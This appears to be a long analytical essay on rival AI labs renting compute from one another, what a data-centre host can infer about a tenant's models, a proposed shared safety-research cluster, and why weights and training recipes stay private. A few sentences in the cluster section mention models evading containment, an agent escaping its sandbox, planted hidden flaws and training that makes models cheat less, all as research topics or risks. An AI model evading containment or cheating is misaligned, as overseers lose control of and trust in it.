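Google designs its own AI chips, called TPUs, and rents them to companies that compete with its Gemini models. In October 2025 Anthropic arranged to use up to a million of them, with more than a gigawatt of capacity due in 2026, according to Sina's *Anthropic 扩大谷歌云 TPU 使用 赋能下一代 Claude 模型* (2026). A gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor. In April 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced a further deal with Google and the chip designer Broadcom. OpenAI also finalised an agreement to buy cloud services from Google in May 2025, as it tried to rely less on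 Microsoft, according to a Reuters report carried in BusinessWorld's *OpenAI to tap Google in unprecedented cloud service deal despite AI rivalry*.

In February 2026, SpaceX bought xAI, which makes the Grok models, and soon began renting out part of xAI's Colossus data centres near Memphis. *Beyond rockets and satellites, SpaceX is quietly building an AI compute business* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes contracts with Anthropic and Google. The table combines that article's figures with Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX*, Techzine's *Google to pay SpaceX $920M every month for xAI compute*, and the later terms in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic and SpaceX* (2026).

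| Seller and buyer | Size | Price and dates |
|---|---|---|
| Google to Anthropic | Over 1 gigawatt in 2026; a 5-gigawatt agreement, with Broadcom, starts in 2027 | $111 billion for Google's cloud, according to a draft filing that Parekh describes |
| Amazon to Anthropic | Up to 5 gigawatts, nearly 1 of them by the end of 2026 | $110 billion, according to the same draft |
| SpaceX to Anthropic | About 325,000 Nvidia chips in the June 2026 terms, and more since | $1.25 billion a month at first; about $3.1 billion once SpaceX has delivered everything, which Anthropic expects in December |
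| SpaceX to Google | About 110,000 Nvidia chips | $920 million a month, October 2026 to June 2029 |

Google thus sells capacity to two rivals while buying it from a third. A spokesperson called the SpaceX rental "bridge capacity" to meet demand for a business product, according to Engadget's *Google will pay SpaceX $920 million a month*. Meta may also start selling capacity. It was in talks in July 2026 to lease some to Anthropic, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Meta in talks to rent some of its billions in AI infrastructure* (2026).

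The sellers have ordinary commercial reasons for these deals. SpaceX told investors it wanted to "monetize unused compute capacity", according to The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*. Google has promised to cover up to $44 billion of rent on data centres it doesn't own, because this helps it sell TPUs (Dina, 2026, *Google now guarantees $44bn of other people's rent*). In each deal the seller earns money and only the buyer uses the chips it pays for, so the deals are trade and poor evidence that labs would give capacity away. But they do show that fierce competitors will run their models in one another's data centres if they need the chips badly enough.

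### What a host can learn about its tenant

Anthropic warned investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which supply its computing and also compete with it, may "gain insight" into its business and computing needs (Forlini 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). Companies list even unlikely risks in filings for investors, so the warning isn't evidence that a supplier has misused anything. Still, because of the way data centres work, suppliers could observe their customers in several ways.

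- The host knows how many chips the tenant rents and when it asks for more.
- Electricity use gives a rough idea of the work. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate and then exchange results in step, so their power use rises and falls together. Chips that answer customers are busiest when the customers are awake.
- Network traffic shows which machines exchange data, how much and how often, even if encryption hides the contents.
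- Someone who controls a machine's basic software, or can tamper with the hardware, may be able to read the data in its memory, including weights and customers' questions. Encrypting files on disk doesn't prevent this, because an ordinary chip has to decrypt them before it can use them.

Traffic alone can give away the approximate size of a model. In one common method of training, several groups of chips each hold a full copy of the model and work on different text. After every step they average their adjustments, and each group sends out about twice the size of the full set of adjustments. If each adjustment takes up two bytes, then:

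number of weights ≈ bytes sent by each group per step / 4

A host that saw each group send 4 terabytes per step could guess that the model had about a trillion weights. The guess could be far off, because labs also compress adjustments and divide the work in other ways. The host can combine this guess with the number of chips and the length of the run to estimate the total computing used, as an inspector would. When the run ends, the host can also guess that a new model is coming. It may therefore learn part of a tenant's release plans from its own electricity meters, even though lawyers would tell the two labs not to exchange such plans.

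Several things limit what a host can find out or use. Contracts and trade-secret law forbid the host from exploiting a tenant's data, and a cloud company caught doing so would scare off other customers. The host can separate the staff who run the data centre from those who build its models. A tenant can rent whole machines and install its own software on them. It can also run meaningless calculations to disguise its power use, though this wastes chips it is paying for. Confidential computing can protect data in memory, but the host can still see the size and timing of the work. Anthropic also uses its own software to spread its work across several suppliers, so no single host sees all of it.

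The Colossus deal is a severe test of these protections. Anthropic uses the capacity mostly to run Claude for its subscribers, and Techopedia quotes Anthropic's chief compute officer, Tom Brown, on moving that work there. Claude's weights, one of Anthropic's most valuable secrets, are therefore on hardware a competitor owns. Anthropic also rents part of Colossus II, where SpaceX was training Grok 5 in May, according to a SpaceX filing that Willison (2026) quotes. Anthropic must have judged either that the protections were good enough or that it needed the capacity too much to refuse.

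A host can also hurt a tenant by taking the chips back. Either side can cancel the SpaceX agreements on 90 days' notice once the first fixed periods end, in January and March 2027. Anthropic could lose the first part of this computing power by early April, possibly before its longer-term replacements are ready, as Cape Fear Advisors point out in *Anthropic, Amended* (2026). Anthropic has begun leasing data centres that other firms will manage for it, partly to depend less on competitors. The rent is $125.2 billion over five years.

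### Owning a cluster together

Partners who own a cluster jointly don't depend on an outside owner's goodwill, but they have to agree on who uses it and when. The fullest recent proposal is for countries. In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) propose that middle-sized economies combine their computing, because few could afford to keep up with the frontier alone. They cite projections that the leading cluster would cost $5.7 billion in 2026 and $20.6 billion in 2028. They accept that such a partnership could start by renting, but warn that renting makes it more dependent on foreign owners over time.

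A frontier lab such as Anthropic doesn't need partners to afford a large cluster. It has committed between $542 billion and $567 billion to future computing and infrastructure, according to Forlini. Joint ownership makes more sense for work that benefits every lab but that none wants to pay for alone, such as basic safety research.

Joint projects can also be slow. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of ITER, an experimental fusion reactor whose cost is shared by rival powers. It is nine years behind schedule, and private fusion companies may overtake it. A computing cluster is much simpler to build than a fusion reactor, but its chips go out of date much faster. If four labs spent two years negotiating over a building, the chips might be outdated by the time it opened.

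### Public research computing

The best-known public scheme in the US is the National AI Research Resource, or NAIRR. The National Science Foundation launched a pilot in January 2024 with other federal agencies and 25 partners outside government. Researchers apply to use government supercomputers, commercial clouds and AI models. At the launch, Nvidia pledged $30 million in support and Microsoft $20 million in cloud credits. OpenAI offered up to $1 million in credits for research on safety, evaluations and social effects. The public sector provides most of the pilot's resources, but the companies' contributions amount to a small pool.

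A few million dollars buys little computing power at today's prices. Under its first terms with SpaceX, Anthropic paid about $3,850 per chip per month. At that rate, Microsoft's $20 million would rent 20,000 chips for about eight days.

Europe has larger public machines. Germany's Jupiter has 24,000 GPUs, the type of chip most labs use for AI, according to Abecassis and colleagues, and the EU plans five "gigafactories" with more than 100,000 AI chips each. Britain's Isambard-AI, in Bristol, has 5,448. But safety researchers share these machines with researchers in climate, medicine and many other fields. Governments pay for the machines, so rival labs can all benefit from the research without giving anything up.

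### One per cent from each of four labs

Imagine that four labs each have a one-gigawatt fleet, about the size of SpaceX's two Colossus sites in July 2026, and that each gives 1% of it to outside safety researchers. Each contributes 10 megawatts, which makes 40 megawatts in all. If each chip needs two kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment, then:

40,000 kilowatts / 2 kilowatts per chip = 20,000 chips

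Assuming two kilowatts each is cautious for older chips. Anthropic's figures for Colossus 1 are more than 300 megawatts and over 220,000 chips, or about 1.4 kilowatts per chip. At that rate, 40 megawatts would run about 29,000 chips.

Nobody seems to keep a total of the computing power available to outside safety researchers, so the imaginary cluster can only be compared with single facilities. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, was lending researchers a cluster of 256 older Nvidia chips. The imaginary cluster has nearly 80 times as many. It is almost as large as the Jupiter supercomputer, and only safety researchers would use it.

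Renting the same capacity would cost about $77 million a month at Anthropic's first SpaceX price, or $167 million at Google's, though the two contracts may cover different kinds of chip. The whole $12 million AI Safety Fund would pay for less than five days. A single lab's share would be $19 million to $42 million a month. Anthropic's spending on computing averaged about $1.9 billion a month in the second quarter of 2026, so its share would have been 1% to 2.2% of that.

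If the chips are as fast and efficient as those in the earlier example of a frontier run, the cluster performs about 6.9 × 10²³ operations a day, or 2.1 × 10²⁵ in a 30-day month. A standard estimate of the computing needed for pretraining is:

operations ≈ 6 × number of weights × fragments of text

The table shows what researchers could do with all 20,000 chips.

| Job | Operations | Time on the whole cluster |
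|---|---|---|
| Train a model with 7 billion weights on a trillion fragments | 4.2 × 10²² | About 1.5 hours |
| Train a model with 100 billion weights on two trillion fragments | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | Under 2 days |
| Repeat the 22 sample intervals from the earlier example of checking a frontier training run | 7 × 10²⁴ | About 10 days |
| Reach the EU's threshold | 10²⁵ | About 2 weeks |
| Carry out the whole frontier run in that example | 3.1 × 10²⁶ | About 15 months |

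In a month, researchers could train nearly 500 of the small models or 17 of the larger ones. This would let them study questions that need many training runs. For example, they could remove different amounts of text about how labs contain their models from the training data, and see whether the resulting models are worse at evading containment. Training several models at each setting would let them tell a real effect from chance. They could also plant a hidden flaw in models and ask other teams to find it, or train sparse autoencoders for every layer of the largest open models. Outsiders could repeat Google's accidental experiment with a penalty on written reasoning, and test whether the effect grows with model size.

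The shared cluster wouldn't give researchers access to Claude or Gemini. They would still have to study open models or train their own, and 15 months is too long to spend imitating a frontier model, because its maker would have replaced it by then. Few labs would put their weights and data on the shared machines to let an examiner check a real training run.

### The case for a shared safety cluster

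The labs would get research they can all use, and each would pay for only a quarter of the computing. Outsiders could also check findings that the public now has to take on trust. Academics can already test claims about small models, but if a lab reports that a safety method works only on models above a certain size, most academics can't afford the training runs needed to check.

The four labs would need a binding contract to prevent free-riding. Equal contributions would leave their order unchanged, but a fifth lab that contributed nothing would gain a little on all of them. The four would also need antitrust advice, because they would be agreeing to withhold capacity from paying customers.

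Labs will object that they have no capacity to spare. SpaceX told US regulators that it could easily replace Anthropic as a customer because of a "shortage of frontier AI compute capacity", Cape Fear Advisors report. Paying in cash doesn't avoid the shortage, because the cluster would have to buy or rent chips that somebody else wants. However, 1% is a modest loss for a fast-growing lab. A fleet that doubles every year grows by 1% in about five days, so giving up 1% would set the lab back by about five days. Labs could lose even less by lending chips at quiet times for experiments that can stop at short notice.

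Misuse is harder to rule out on a machine that can pass the EU's threshold in two weeks. The operator could require a special review for any job above 10²⁴ operations, which would take the whole cluster about 35 hours. It could enforce this by tracking how many chips each job uses and for how long, the same measurements that make a commercial host worrying. It would have to count related jobs together so that a team couldn't avoid review by splitting one big run into many small ones. Under any size limit, a small experiment could still produce an idea that makes models more capable, so reviewers would also have to look at what each project is trying to find out.

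In a shared facility, one intruder could also steal unpublished work from dozens of teams, and one fault could stop all of them at once. The models themselves may pose a greater danger. Researchers would use the cluster to train models that misbehave, and an agent that escaped its sandbox could reach thousands of powerful chips.

The donated chips would probably not form one machine. Google would most likely give TPUs, Amazon has its own chips, and other labs rely heavily on Nvidia's, so the cluster might be four sites with 5,000 chips each. Researchers would have to adapt their software to each kind of chip, but a break-in or fault at one site need not affect the others, and a single run at one site would take two months to reach the EU's threshold. Each site could still train one of the small models in about six hours. An independent operator would have to control the software at every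 site, because otherwise each donor could watch the outside researchers as closely as any commercial host can watch its tenants.

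## Why do weights and training recipes stay outside the pool?

Rival labs have given one another warnings, tests and research for safety, but none has publicly done the same with its best model's weights or training recipe. SpaceX owns some of the machines that hold Claude's weights, but it rents them out and has no right to use the model.

### What each would give a rival

A rival that received the weights would have a finished product. It could sell access to the model almost immediately, train it further or remove its refusals. Copying the weights costs almost nothing. A trillion weights at one byte each make a one-terabyte file, the same size as in the earlier example, where the theft took about 13 minutes over a 10-gigabit link.

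Epoch AI lists one model of this size, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, as having about a trillion weights. Making a leading model is far more expensive than copying one. Abecassis and colleagues estimate that the leading training run cost about $480 million in 2025 and project $1.1 billion for 2026, though they warn that the figures are rough.

However, weights lose their value quickly. OpenAI and Anthropic have recently released a new model every 51 days on average, according to *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026). A rival with a copy of one model would therefore soon need another.

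A recipe lets the rival make its own. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measure an improved training method by its compute-equivalent gain. If the old method needs an amount of computing C to reach some level of performance, and the new one needs only C / f, the gain is f. With a gain of 3, a $1 billion run does the work of a $3 billion one. The value of the recipe for any run is:

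value = (f − 1) × spending on the run

The gain is $2 billion for the first run, and another $4 billion if the lab spends $2 billion on the next. It recurs until rivals find the same improvements or a better method replaces them.

Much smaller improvements are also worth guarding. Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Says Spies Are After $100 Million AI Secrets* quotes Amodei as saying in 2025 that some were "$100 million secrets that are a few lines of code". He had reason to stress their value because he was asking for government help against espionage. But on a $1 billion run, a change that raises efficiency by 10% is worth $100 million.

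A rival might gain less from a recipe than its owner did, because improvements overlap. Gundlach and colleagues multiplied the separate gains from several changes to an older kind of model and got a predicted 21.7-fold gain. Together, the changes delivered only a 7.9-fold gain. A lab that already uses half the tricks in a recipe can't expect the full benefit of the rest.

Some gains also grow with the amount of computing. In the same experiments, the transformer's advantage over the older design rose from about 8 times to 29 times as the researchers set higher performance targets. They tested only very small models, so the figures may not hold at the frontier. If the pattern does hold, a shared recipe would most help the labs with the most computing, which are the owner's closest competitors.

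### Every copy is another target

In the earlier example of five labs, a thief had a 2% chance each year of stealing the weights from each of the four strong labs, and a 26.2% chance of stealing them from at least one of the five. A model at a strong lab faces only the 2% risk if each lab keeps its own weights, but every model faces the 26.2% risk if all five labs hold copies of all five models. A single break-in would then expose five models instead of one. The strong labs would want the weak one to match their security before they shared anything, which might take years.

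Nobody can recall a stolen copy of a model's weights. Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model only to researchers who applied for them, but someone leaked them in March 2023. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes the many derivative models that followed.

A training recipe is harder to guard than weights because the valuable part may be a single idea. RAND notes that the most valuable insights are often compact, widely applicable and easy to transfer, and so easy to leak. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that labs probably neglect the security of such insights more than the security of weights.

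### How quickly do rivals catch up?

If rivals soon learn everything anyway, labs lose little by sharing. There is a good deal of evidence for this view.

Researchers change jobs and take their experience with them. *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (2026) cites earlier evidence of "learning by hiring", in which firms acquire technical know-how by recruiting engineers from companies that have it. Even when a confidentiality agreement can stop engineers from handing over documents, they still remember which experiments failed.

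Much of any training recipe is already public. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) lists the innovations behind Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. Those behind Llama 3 include several published methods from US and Canadian companies for dividing training among many chips.

Knowing that something is possible also helps others reproduce it. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that several labs built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one, o1, although OpenAI had published little about how o1 worked. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release.

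Distillation can transfer a model's abilities without its training recipe, and labs have tried to counter it together since at least April 2026. Epoch AI guesses that it lets a developer approach a frontier model's broad abilities with several times less compute. It works less well when the copy is much smaller. DeepSeek's R1 scored 71.5% on a test of difficult science questions, while a distilled copy with 1.5 billion weights scored 33.8%.

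The best open-weight models, which anyone can download, are usually only months behind the best closed ones. The table combines findings from AISI, SemiAnalysis and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

| Comparison | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Open models behind closed ones overall, October 2025 | About 3 months | Epoch AI |
| Open models behind closed ones overall, from January 2026 | 4 months on average | Epoch AI |
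| Open models behind closed ones in cyber abilities, October 2026 | 6–7 months | Epoch AI |
| GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model, behind closed ones in cyber abilities | 4–7 months | AISI |
| Chinese models behind US ones since 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 | Epoch AI |
| Time for an open model to match OpenAI's o1-preview | 8.5 months | Cloutier and colleagues |
| Time for an open model to match Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.8 months | Cloutier and colleagues |

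Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the time open models take to catch up halves with each new era of AI. They base this on only three eras, and Epoch AI's overall figures show no such decrease between 2025 and 2026.

These lags are an imperfect measure of how fast secrets spread. A follower may have found a method itself or bought more chips, and developers can train for the benchmarks used to compare their models. Labs also finish models well before they release them. Cloutier and colleagues put the delay at 218 days for GPT-4, and at no more than about 114 days from the end of Mythos's training to the release of Fable. A follower four months behind the public model may therefore be further behind the one the lab uses internally.

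### What is secrecy worth?

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) is the largest attempt to measure the value of private methods. It compared 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, using each model's computing power, release date and developer to explain its score on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Computing power accounted for 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier.

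Computing dominates partly because the best model at the end of the period used roughly 5,000 times as much of it as the best one at the start. Two rivals with similar budgets differ far less in computing, so the better recipe can still decide which of them leads.

The study's own estimates give an idea of the size of the advantage. A tenfold increase in computing adds 0.789 to a model's score on the scale the researchers used. Being an OpenAI model adds 0.805, compared with 0.535 for a Meta model. The difference is 0.27, so OpenAI's advantage over Meta in computing terms was:

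10^(0.27 / 0.789) ≈ 2.2

A gain of 2.2 is worth $1.2 billion on a $1 billion run, and is not far from the illustrative gain of 3. But the estimates for individual companies are imprecise, and the researchers had to use outside guesses at the size of many closed models. They also left out reasoning models, which now dominate the frontier.

Private methods mattered more for small models, where some developers were up to 61 times as efficient as others. Part of this gap may come from distillation, since Mertens and colleagues count the use of a stronger "teacher" model among a company's private techniques. Efficiency also varied within companies. After allowing for developer and date, models near the top of the range were 41 times as efficient as those near the bottom. Even a lab using its own recipe can't be sure of a good result, so a rival that received only the documents might struggle.

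Followers also need time to use what they learn. Epoch AI points out that even if a follower understood a new method on the day of release, it might need three months to train a model with it. The Chinese labs MiniMax and Zhipu still use much more computing for experiments than for final training runs, so even with copying, they still have to find out what works. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) uses a mathematical model to argue that secrecy at the leading labs could slow smaller developers considerably, but that they would still catch up eventually if the field shared some of its progress.

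A secret that lasts only a few months can still be worth keeping. Cloutier and colleagues put Anthropic's revenue at more than $65 billion a year, or about $22 billion every four months. If a tenth of that depended on having a better model than its rivals, a four-month lead would bring in more than $2 billion.

### Trade secrets in court

Labs also sue to protect their secrets. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* say companies rely on these suits because they compete fiercely for engineers and have few other legal protections for AI technology. A patent would require a lab to publish its invention.

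In the best-known dispute between frontier labs, xAI accused OpenAI of hiring away its staff to obtain source code and other secrets. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats X.AI Trade Secrets Lawsuit Over Ex-Staff, Code* (2026), Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case in February because xAI had pointed to eight employees who left for OpenAI around the same time, but not to any misconduct by OpenAI itself.

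xAI tried again, and Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) reports that Lin dismissed the new version on 15 June without letting xAI amend it. The revised case concerned an engineer named Li, who had intended to join OpenAI. xAI argued that OpenAI wanted to know about Grok's development and advanced training techniques. Konduparty (2026) reports that the judge found no evidence that OpenAI had induced Li to reveal secrets or that its staff knew of any disclosure. She considered it routine to ask job candidates about their previous work. OpenAI said Li never worked there.

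Apple's July 2026 lawsuit against OpenAI involves more concrete material. The Irish Times' *Apple sues OpenAI and two former employees for alleged theft* (2026) reports an allegation that one former employee kept a company laptop and used a login flaw to download dozens of confidential files. The files concern hardware, so the case has little bearing on training recipes.

The lawsuits suggest that companies value their secrets, but xAI's defeat also shows that the law does little to stop know-how from moving with staff. Even when a court can order an engineer to return files, it can't easily separate what they learned at one lab from the general skill they bring to the next.

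A pool would make that problem worse. If a lab showed its recipe to a rival's engineers for safety work, the engineers would have learned it legitimately. The lab would then have to prove that they later used the recipe for something else, perhaps in a model whose training the lab had no right to inspect.

### Why followers publish and leaders don't

Some developers publish their weights, and many of them also publish much of their recipe. Most of these developers are not in the lead, because a leader has more sales to lose. Suppose, using invented figures, that publishing a model would halve a lab's sales of access to it but bring in benefits worth $100 million from new users, outside improvements and easier recruitment. A leader with $10 billion in sales would lose $5 billion of them and finish $4.9 billion behind, while a follower with $100 million in sales would lose $50 million and finish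 $50 million ahead.

The follower also has fewer secrets to protect, because the leader may already know most of the follower's methods. Epoch AI notes that labs with more computing power can copy from labs with less, especially when the models are open.

If this explanation is right, labs should change their policies as their positions change, and several have. Baidu gave up its commitment to closed models after DeepSeek's success with R1. Alibaba has recently moved towards closed releases as its models have improved. Meta fits this explanation less well, because it released Muse Spark without its weights in April 2026, while the company was still somewhat behind the leaders. Mark Zuckerberg had argued for open models in 2024, and Meta apparently plans to offer open versions eventually.

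Publishing a model does not guarantee success for a lab that trails the leaders. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI models, counts four substantial sellers of closed models but describes the market for open models as so crowded that only the most successful get any adoption.

Even leading labs publish models that don't threaten their main business. In August 2025 OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which scored about 141 on Epoch AI's general index of ability. GPT-5, which OpenAI released two days later without its weights, scored 150.

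The public may have its own reasons to want the leading labs to keep their recipes private. A recipe is meant to make models more capable for the same money, so sharing one would do little besides advance capabilities. If all the leading labs exchanged recipes, they would avoid duplicated work but probably reach dangerous abilities sooner.

### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

OpenAI once promised to go beyond limited pooling under certain conditions. Its 2018 charter said that if a "value-aligned" and "safety-conscious" project came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI), OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". The charter describes AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

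A leader usually refuses to share because a follower could use the help to catch up. The promise avoids this obstacle because the follower drops out of the race and helps the leader.

But the follower would give up its business, and it would also decide whether the conditions had been met. It would have to judge a competitor's values, safety and chance of success, each of which leaves room for excuses. Several labs might also be close at once, and each could wait for another to step aside. The charter left the details to "case-by-case agreements".

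OpenAI never used the clause. The new principles it published in April 2026 omit the promise, according to Euronews (2026), but the charter is still on the company's website.

A lab may lawfully decide on its own to stop competing. But if two labs agreed that one would stop and lend the other its staff, chips and training recipe, antitrust authorities would probably treat the agreement much like a merger.

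### The Oxford plan to pretrain together

Under the blueprint by Abecassis and colleagues, published by an AI governance group at Oxford, middle-sized economies would pretrain a model together, sharing the most expensive part of the training recipe. Companies in each country would then do the later training and build their own products.

The division is based on how costs grow. A developer pays for pretraining once, however many people use the model, while the cost of answering users rises with their number. The blueprint projects that the leading training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028, so four equal partners would pay $1.65 billion each.

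Partners would protect the secrets they brought and agree on how to share those they developed together. The blueprint suggests that each might receive licensing rights in proportion to the money, chips, data or staff it contributed. It leaves open whether the partnership would license the model, run it centrally or publish it.

Abecassis and colleagues also argue that these countries shouldn't simply use open models from abroad. Licences can restrict military use, and governments may stop companies from releasing the most powerful models. A country that always follows the leaders would also forgo much of the income that funds the next round of research.

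The plan suits these countries because few of them have a frontier recipe to lose. Four labs like OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could also save almost $5 billion each by splitting the cost of a $6.6 billion run, but the one with the best pretraining methods would have to share them with the other three. All four would hold the same weights, so any hidden flaw in the shared model could end up in all their products.

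### When does pooling become a merger?

A pool can amount to a merger even if no shares change hands. In 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of the AI start-up Inflection and licensed its models, without buying the company. Britain's competition authority ruled that this counted as a merger, then allowed it. Microsoft also has rights to use OpenAI's models, but it invested more than $10 billion and took a large stake in the company. Access to another company's most valuable models has tended to come with ownership or something close to it.

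One practical test is whether a lab could leave the pool and still build its next model. A lab that left the Frontier Model Forum would miss its rivals' warnings but could keep building models as before. A lab that had relied on joint pretraining for several years might no longer have the staff, data or experience to pretrain a model alone.

Labs that share a base model also have to decide together when to start training, what data to use and when the model is ready. These choices determine much of what each lab can sell and when. The labs might still have separate owners and brands, but they would compete mainly on later training, products and price.

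### The grey area

Older weights are the easiest to share. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for a home computer matched frontier performance within a year. The weights of a model much more than a year old therefore give a rival few abilities it couldn't get by downloading an open model. The lab should check each dangerous field separately, since open models have lagged further behind in cyber abilities than overall. Old weights can still reveal parts of an architecture that the lab continues to use, or private text that the model memorised.

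Labs could also train small models together for safety research. A model with 7 billion weights costs very little by their standards. But Mertens and colleagues found that developers differ most in their small models, so a joint model built with everyone's best methods would expose some of the most distinctive know-how. The labs should use only published methods, which are good enough for studying behaviour rather than winning customers. Findings may not carry over to frontier models, partly because some methods work differently at larger scales.

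A custodian could hold a copy of a lab's current weights, for example so that investigators could examine the model if the lab went bankrupt, but the copy would be another target for thieves. Encryption would help if the lab and the custodian each held half of the key. If each half had an independent 2% chance of being stolen in a year, the chance of both being stolen would be 0.04%. But anyone running the model would have to decrypt it first. For most examinations, access to the model on the lab's own machines would avoid the need for an extra copy.

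The hardest cases are safety methods that a lab can't describe without revealing part of its recipe. Suppose a lab discovers that training on tasks in a certain order makes a model cheat less and also raises efficiency by 5%. A rival that used this order on a $1 billion run would gain computing worth $50 million. Assume the lab would lose as much in competitive advantage. If an accident at the rival would cost the lab $2 billion, and the method lowers the chance of an accident by two percentage points, the lab gains only $40 million by sharing, so it will keep the method to itself. If the method lowers the chance by three points, the lab gains $60 million and should share it.

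The lab could also publish the method later. If rivals are likely to find the efficiency gain within four to eight months anyway, the $50 million loss shrinks the longer the lab waits, while the method may still prevent accidents. The lab could immediately show the method to outside evaluators to check that it works, and commit to publishing it on a fixed date. Rivals' models would be less safe during the delay, so waiting makes more sense for gradual improvements than for fixing a flaw that could soon cause an accident.
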